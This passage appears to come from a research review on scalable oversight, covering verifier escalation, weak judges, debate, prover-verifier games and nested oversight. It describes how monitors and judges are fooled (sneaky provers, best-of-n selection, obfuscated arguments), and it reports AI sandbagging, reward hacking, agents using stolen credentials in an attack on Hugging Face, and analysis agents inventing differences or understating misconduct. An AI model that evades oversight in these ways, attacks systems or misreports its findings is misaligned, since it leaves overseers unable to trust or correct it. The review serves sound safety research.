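The guarantee assumes that new cases come from the same distribution as the labelled ones, which SSV doesn't require. Jung and colleagues tested a departure from this assumption by setting the thresholds on responses from one group of models and judging responses from another. The system still met its target in more than 90% of runs. But they divided the models at random, so the test doesn't show what happens when the new responses come from stronger models, whose errors Zhou, Xu and colleagues found harder for verifiers to catch.

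Several systems extend this approach. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) looks up evidence when a judge is uncertain, before handing the case to a person. *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (2026) divides the permitted error among the stages of a cascade. This division also shows which stage contributes most to the error.

### When the weak verifier's confidence is enough

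All these systems escalate the steps on which the weak verifier is least confident, which isn't always where the strong verifier helps most. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, derive the best rule when the second model can also be wrong. The system should pass on a case only if

P(second model is right) − P(first model is right) > c,

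where c is the cost of using the second model, measured in errors. Suppose c is 0.1 and a system has two steps to check:

| Step | Weak verifier right | Strong verifier right | Gain from escalating |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 60% | 65% | 5 points |
| Second | 80% | 99% | 19 points |

A confidence threshold of 0.7 escalates the first step and keeps the weak verdict on the second. The best rule does the opposite.

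Confidence alone is enough to decide which cases to escalate if ranking cases by the first model's chance of being right gives the same order as ranking them by its advantage over the second model. This holds when the second model is equally reliable on every case, as with Kiyani and colleagues' strong verifier, which is always right.

Jitkrittum and colleagues tested the exceptions on image classifiers. In one experiment, the second model had learned mainly to distinguish dog breeds, but a confidence threshold sent it difficult pictures of all kinds, including many it was bad at. In another, some classes had random labels, so neither model could do better than chance on them, and the confidence threshold escalated images from those classes to no benefit. A small network did better in both experiments by estimating, from the first model's output, how likely the second model was to be right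 or how much it would improve on the first. In one test, though, such a network fitted its training data closely and did poorly on new images.

For reasoning steps, the hardest problems may resemble the classes with random labels. Zhou, Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4o had little advantage over a 7-billion-parameter verifier on the hardest problems. If the weak verifier is also least confident on those problems, a confidence threshold will mostly send the strong verifier the problems where it helps least.

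Low confidence can also be a poor signal for escalation in a cascade of language models. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026), the most accurate judge passes its least confident cases to other judges. For three of the five kinds of error tested, accuracy was highest when the judge passed on 20% to 30% of cases, and it eventually fell when the judge passed on more. For a fourth, accuracy fell at every share tested.

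## Weak evaluators overseeing stronger models

Escalation is only as reliable as the verifier that receives the doubtful cases. In speculative reasoning, that verifier is the target model, whose verdicts are correct by definition because the system only tries to match it. Scalable oversight has no such standard. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun et al., 2022) defines it as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform us "on most skills relevant to the task at hand". To save time and money, many experiments replace the human supervisor with a weaker language model.

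The case for confidence-gated escalation in this setting has three premises:

1. A weak evaluator can correctly check most of a strong model's steps.
2. Its confidence is low on the steps it can't check.
3. A stronger, reliable verifier is available for those steps.

Suppose a weak evaluator is confident about 90% of steps, judges 99% of those correctly, and escalates the other 10% to a strong verifier. If the strong verifier judges 99% of the escalated steps correctly, 1% of all verdicts are wrong. If it judges 60% of them correctly, almost 5% of all verdicts are wrong, and about four fifths of those errors come from the escalated steps.

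### What a weak evaluator can check

Bowman and colleagues found some support for the premise that much of the work can be checked. People who worked through difficult tasks by chatting with an unreliable model did substantially better than the model alone, and better than they did without help. They must have rejected some of the model's mistakes while using its good answers.

Models can also do well at reviewing records of an AI agent's actions. In 2025, the evaluation organization METR had people label misbehaviour in agents' transcripts, and Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, had newer models audit the same transcripts. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the best auditors caught nearly all reward hacking (cheating on a task's scoring) and about 80% of sandbagging (hiding ability).

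At these rates, most flags are wrong when misbehaviour is rare. If 1,000 of 100,000 transcripts contain sandbagging, the auditor flags 800 of them along with 4,950 transcripts without it, so only 14% of its flags are right. Hall and Thompson conclude that AI auditors are useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is but can't yet catch nearly every case. The estimate is also unreliable unless the error rates are known precisely. In this example, if the false-alarm rate were 5.5% and the investigators believed it was 5%, they would estimate that 1.7% of transcripts contained sandbagging instead of 1%.

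The newer auditors, including GPT-6 Astra, are also much more capable than the agents whose transcripts they read, such as OpenAI's o3. The test is therefore closer to a strong model auditing a weaker one. In mathematics, verifiers missed more errors when a stronger model wrote the solution, which suggests that using a weak model to audit a stronger one would be harder.

### Weak judges and strong advisers

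Much of the early evidence on weak judges comes from Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024). *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* compares consultancy and debate with having the judge answer alone. In consultancy, one adviser argues for an answer and the judge asks it questions. In debate, two copies of the adviser argue for opposite answers over three rounds. The judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Gemini Pro 1.5, the strongest of the four, which also served as the adviser. They were tested on 128 two-answer questions from each of nine datasets.

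On some tasks, only the advisers could read the article that contained the answer. Debate then helped every judge except Gemma 7B, but all the judges did better still when they read the article themselves. The more relevant tasks for oversight are those in which the adviser has no extra information and differs from the judge only in ability. For text questions of this kind, covering mathematics, logic and general knowledge, the results were mixed:

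| Judge | Accuracy with debate, compared with answering alone |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Lower |
| GPT-3.5 | Higher (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | No significant difference (p = 0.1) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 | Lower |

Debate beat consultancy on every task, but Kenton and colleagues note that consultancy was an easy baseline because they assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time.

In other cases, the adviser argued for the answer it would have chosen itself. On the text questions without an article, it chose correctly 84% of the time. In consultancy, the judges were about as convinced by its wrong choices as by its right ones. A judge that always agreed with this adviser would be right 84% of the time without catching any errors. In debate, judges rejected the adviser's wrong choices much more often than in consultancy, but they also rejected more of its right ones.

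Asking the judges to reason before answering either made no significant difference or lowered their accuracy. Kenton and colleagues suspect that a weak judge's own reasoning leads it to disregard better arguments from the advisers. More rounds of debate didn't help, and stronger debaters raised accuracy only slightly.

These models are now old, and the experiment prompted them to argue without training them to win. Their earlier training also encouraged honesty, which may have made them worse at defending wrong answers. A model trained to persuade the judge could be harder to oversee.

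### Work written to please the judge

An evaluator's verdicts often affect the work it evaluates next, either through training or because a system keeps the highest-scoring of several attempts. This undermines the assumption that the evaluator has low confidence when it is wrong.

Suppose a judge approves 2% of a model's wrong solutions with high confidence, and the model faces a problem it can't solve. A single attempt has a 2% chance of getting this approval. If the system makes 50 independent attempts and keeps the one the judge scores highest, the chance of ending up with a confidently approved wrong solution rises to 64%. Training on the judge's scores also favors such solutions, because it rewards any feature that raises the score, including features of wrong solutions. A confidence threshold won't filter them out, because the judge's confidence in them is high. Random audits can find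 them, but only if the auditor recognizes the mistakes.

Balcan and colleagues prove that this kind of feedback matters even when nobody is trying to deceive the verifier. They compare a verifier that learns from the steps that follow from its own verdicts with one that learns from recorded exchanges between the generator and an expert. In their example, one wrong rejection leads the generator to write steps that hardly ever occur in the recordings, including a wrong one. With the same amount of data, the verifier trained on recordings can wrongly accept much more often, by a factor that grows with the complexity of the class of verifiers it is chosen from.

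The better method requires an expert to find the first error in each new solution. Balcan and colleagues show that a small set of correct solutions can replace the expert if it includes every correct solution to each problem. When problems are too hard for any trusted expert, a supervisor may have neither an expert to find errors nor a complete set of correct solutions.

### Escalating to the model under review

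If the model being checked is the strongest available, its steps can't be escalated to a stronger verifier. Asking it to check its own steps can catch slips, but it will probably miss mistakes that come from gaps in its knowledge.

Adding a different model of similar strength as a second verifier helps only if it makes different mistakes. Suppose each verifier misses 30% of wrong steps. If their errors are independent, 9% of wrong steps get past both. If they miss the same steps, the second check catches nothing new and 30% still get through.

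Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how much two models' mistakes overlap beyond what their accuracies would produce by chance. They found that judges favour models whose mistakes resemble their own, and that mistakes become more alike as models become more capable. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) notes that studies of judge bias report errors in the same direction across model families. Its own experiments cover only one family, and it describes the agreement between studies as suggestive and no substitute for replication.

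METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines about 700 OpenAI agents that joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. About 5% of the agents under investigation were running the same model.

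The analysis agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time. One left a large amount of data out of a draft figure, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the perspective of the agent whose transcript they were reading. One summary did not make clear that an agent had used stolen credentials for a plainly malicious and deceptive action. The investigators had another analysis agent review the case, but it moved further from the truth by suggesting that the first might have *overstated* the concern.

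The investigators tried to check this work by hand, but the agents produced well over 1,000 pages of analysis, much of it hard to interpret without reading the transcripts. They believe a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors. They also say an investigation on this scale would have been impossible in the time available without AI. They noticed no case of GPT-5.6 Sol lying, but they aren't confident they would have detected it.

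### How many trusted labels a judge can save

When measuring a model's overall accuracy, people can correct a judge's bias without checking every answer. The judge scores thousands of answers, and people label a few hundred of them. They then use the gap between the judge's scores and their own labels on those few hundred to correct for the judge's bias on the rest.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, work out how much labelling this can save. They prove that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no method of correction can reduce the number of trusted labels by more than half. The reason lies in the correlation ρ between the judge's verdicts and the truth. Even with unlimited verdicts from the judge, the standard correction reduces the number of labels by a factor of at most

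1/(1 − ρ²).

Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, and 90 of the judge's 100 verdicts are right. The most useful judge with that accuracy catches all ten wrong answers but also rejects ten correct ones. Its ρ² is 0.44, which reduces the number of labels needed by a factor of 1.8, so a study that needed 1,000 labels would need about 556. If the judge instead catches only five of the wrong answers and rejects five correct ones, the study needs about 800.

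Dorner and colleagues found even smaller savings in their experiments. Their theorem shows that a few trusted labels can't turn many weak verdicts into a precise measurement of a stronger model. The theorem is about average accuracy, so a weak judge could still find particular errors.

### Building up trust in stages

Another proposal is to build a strong verifier in stages. People start with a model they trust and use it to oversee a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) calls this nested scalable oversight and estimates how often it would work.

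Engels and colleagues used Elo ratings, which come from chess and convert a difference in skill into a chance of winning. A player rated 400 points below an opponent is expected to win one game in 11. Models played four games, each with an overseer and an adversary, and received a separate rating for each role. The researchers then related these ratings to the models' scores on Chatbot Arena, their measure of general ability.

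The games differ in which side benefits more from greater ability. In debate, more capable judges did better, but more capable debaters were no better at persuading the judge. In a game about finding hidden faults in code, greater ability helped the adversary more. Stronger adversaries gained mostly by producing working faults more often, and their working faults were no harder to detect than those from weaker models.

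Every stage has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each stage. Suppose the strongest model is 1,000 points above the trusted one in general ability, skill in the game rises at the same rate, and the overseer has a 400-point advantage when the two sides are equally able. Under the formula used by Engels and colleagues, direct oversight of the strongest model succeeds 3% of the time. With five stages, each succeeds 76% of the time and the overall chance is 25%, the highest for any number of stages. Without the 400-point advantage, direct oversight succeeds about 0.3% of the time, and adding stages doesn't help.

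For a gap of 400 points, the best number of stages gave these estimates:

| Game | Overseer's task | Chance that oversight succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the correct side | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify a hidden opponent through discussion | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Find a hidden fault in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Contain an AI in a simulated company | 9.4% |

Debate's figure is much higher than the others, but a debate judge would be right 50% of the time by guessing. All the rates fall as the gap between the evaluator and the stronger model widens.

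The estimates come from simple games in which models were prompted to play the adversary. They also assume that each stage is independent. In practice, if an overseer misses a fault in the next model, that model might have the same blind spot when it becomes the overseer, so errors could accumulate.

### Experts, proof checkers and tests

Human experts are the obvious substitute for a stronger model, and in many fields they are still the standard for judging everything else. But they are slow, expensive and not always reliable. *Detecting Research Sabotage with Debate & Slopvestigators* (Yudelson, Oza and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark on which people were poor at telling subtly sabotaged research code from the genuine version.

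Programs can check some kinds of work much more reliably than people can. A proof checker such as Lean confirms that every step of a formal proof follows from the rules, however capable the model that wrote it. The weak evaluator then only has to judge whether the formal statement matches the intended claim. Tests play a similar role for code, but passing them shows only that the program works on the cases they cover. An evaluator can't use either method directly to settle questions such as whether a research plan is promising.

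In *Foundation Models for Oversight*, Steinhardt (2026) proposes extending this approach to questions about a model's behaviour. A specially trained assistant would turn each question into a short program and predict what the program returns. Steinhardt argues that the training data "can never be 'wrong'" because running the program gives the answer.

That is true of the program's output, but the program may not capture the original question. Steinhardt's example tests for sandbagging by giving a model the same kind of tasks with and without a notice that this is a safety evaluation. Another model, Qwen3-32B, rates the skill of each reply from 0 to 10, and the program reports sandbagging if the average rating is more than 1.5 points lower with the notice. If Qwen3-32B can't recognize skilled work, the program still runs without errors but returns a misleading answer. Under the plan, a human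 examines the data and runs the code, which is easier than reading every transcript but still depends on someone noticing a bad test.

### Debate and solutions written to be checked

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) explains that debate and prover-verifier games both set models against each other to bring out information a weak judge might miss.

In the newest test of debate, Yudelson and colleagues found little or no benefit over a single judge on the sabotaged research code. Using many agents in parallel, each looking for one specific kind of fault, improved the AUROC by about 0.09 over a single judge, but the difference was within the noise. If the improvement holds up, giving a weak evaluator a narrower question may help it more than letting it hear a debate on a broad one.

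Prover-verifier games train the strong model to write solutions that a weak verifier can check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) tried this on grade-school mathematics in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. They repeated three kinds of training:

- A small verifier learns to predict whether a solution is correct.
- A "helpful" prover earns a reward for correct solutions that the verifier accepts.
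- A "sneaky" prover earns a reward for incorrect solutions that the verifier accepts.

The sneaky prover keeps finding the verifier's confident mistakes, and the verifier then trains on them, which addresses the weakness of a fixed judge. Over the rounds, the verifier became harder to deceive and the helpful prover became more accurate. People working under a time limit also became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions but worse at judging the sneaky prover's.

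Training only for correct answers still produced a more accurate model, but its solutions were harder to check. The method also requires known answers during training, because the rewards depend on whether each solution is correct. Grade-school problems have such answers, but for problems that no trusted person can solve, the verifier would have to generalize from easier ones.

### Combining weak verifiers

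In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2026) build a stronger verifier out of many weak ones. Their system, Weaver, has a model write many answers to each question and uses the verifiers' combined scores to choose one.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues used 33 verifiers with 7 billion to 72 billion parameters to judge answers from Llama 3.3 70B. The verifiers' success rates differed by up to 37.5 percentage points, so weighting them equally let bad verifiers outweigh good ones. Weights based on the true labels improved accuracy by up to 11.2 points, but when the weights were learned from only 1% of the labels, accuracy fell by 20.1% on average.

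Weaver uses the 1% mainly to estimate what share of the answers is correct. It turns the verifiers' scores into votes, removes uninformative verifiers and estimates how accurate the others are from how often they agree. A simplified version with three verifiers shows how this is possible. It assumes that each verifier is equally accurate on correct and incorrect answers, does better than chance, and errs independently of the others.

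| Pair | Agreement rate | Twice the rate, minus one |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 74% | 0.48 |
| A and C | 66% | 0.32 |
| B and C | 62% | 0.24 |

If a verifier is right with probability a, let c = 2a − 1. Independence implies that the last column is the product of the two verifiers' values of c. Therefore

c for A = √(0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24) = 0.8,

which means A is right 90% of the time. The same calculation gives 80% for B and 70% for C. No one has had to label an answer.

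Weaver then gives more weight to the votes of more accurate verifiers. A vote from a verifier that is right 90% of the time shifts the odds by a factor of 9, while two votes from verifiers that are right 70% of the time together shift them by a factor of only 5.4.

When Weaver selected from Llama 3.3 70B's answers, 87.7% of its selections were correct on average, about the same as OpenAI's o3-mini, a model trained to reason at length. On models of this size, Weaver improved accuracy by 14.5% over taking the first answer. Saad-Falcon and colleagues also trained a 400-million-parameter model to reproduce Weaver's combined scores. It kept 98.7% of Weaver's accuracy and reduced verification compute by up to 99.97%.

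The method's weakness is its assumption that verifiers don't share errors. Suppose A is still right 90% of the time, but B and C are right only 70% of the time and always make the same mistakes. B and C now always agree, and each agrees with A 66% of the time. The calculation then gives accuracies of 100% for B and C and only 66% for A. Weaver's full method fits more equations but makes the same assumption. If models' mistakes are becoming more alike, as Goel and colleagues found, agreement among verifiers will become less informative.

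Weaver's verifiers are weak only compared with a perfect verifier. Some had as many parameters as the model that wrote the answers, and that model hadn't been trained to get high scores from them. The results are good evidence for combining fallible verifiers that are about as strong as the model they check, but they don't establish that a group of much weaker verifiers could oversee a stronger model.

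### Optimists and sceptics

Researchers disagree sharply about whether any of these substitutes will be enough. In August 2026, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent sceptic, debated Geoffrey Irving, who helped invent debate as an oversight method. *Transcript*, by the LessWrong user gustaf (2026), records Yudkowsky's view that aligning superintelligent AI is "beyond the reach of current human institutions or their close neighbors". Irving signalled that he strongly disagreed.

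Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center, takes a position between them. According to *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he expects better graders to help for the next few generations of models but thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. He hopes AI systems will find the solution, but someone or something would still have to recognize a good solution among many bad ones.

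*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Hilton, Marie_DB and colleagues, 2025) gives one of the more detailed optimistic arguments. According to the paper, debate could provide a training objective that captures what people want, but only with good human input, a guarantee that training explores enough possible behaviour and a solution to the obfuscated arguments problem.

An obfuscated argument is a long argument with a mistake that nobody can locate, including the opposing debater. Suppose an argument has 100 steps, exactly one is wrong, and all of them look equally plausible. The honest debater may know that the conclusion is false but can't point to the faulty step. An evaluator that gives every step a 99% chance of being right is perfectly calibrated, but its scores are no help in choosing which step to escalate. The only safe response is to reject the whole argument, but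 that policy would also reject many long arguments that are sound.

Irving says that later oversight experiments have lacked the statistical power to detect this problem. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment, for example, with 128 questions and a judge that is right 75% of the time, the standard error is 3.8 percentage points. If obfuscated arguments decided 3% of the debates, they would lower the judge's accuracy by at most three points, too small a loss to detect reliably with a single task of that size.
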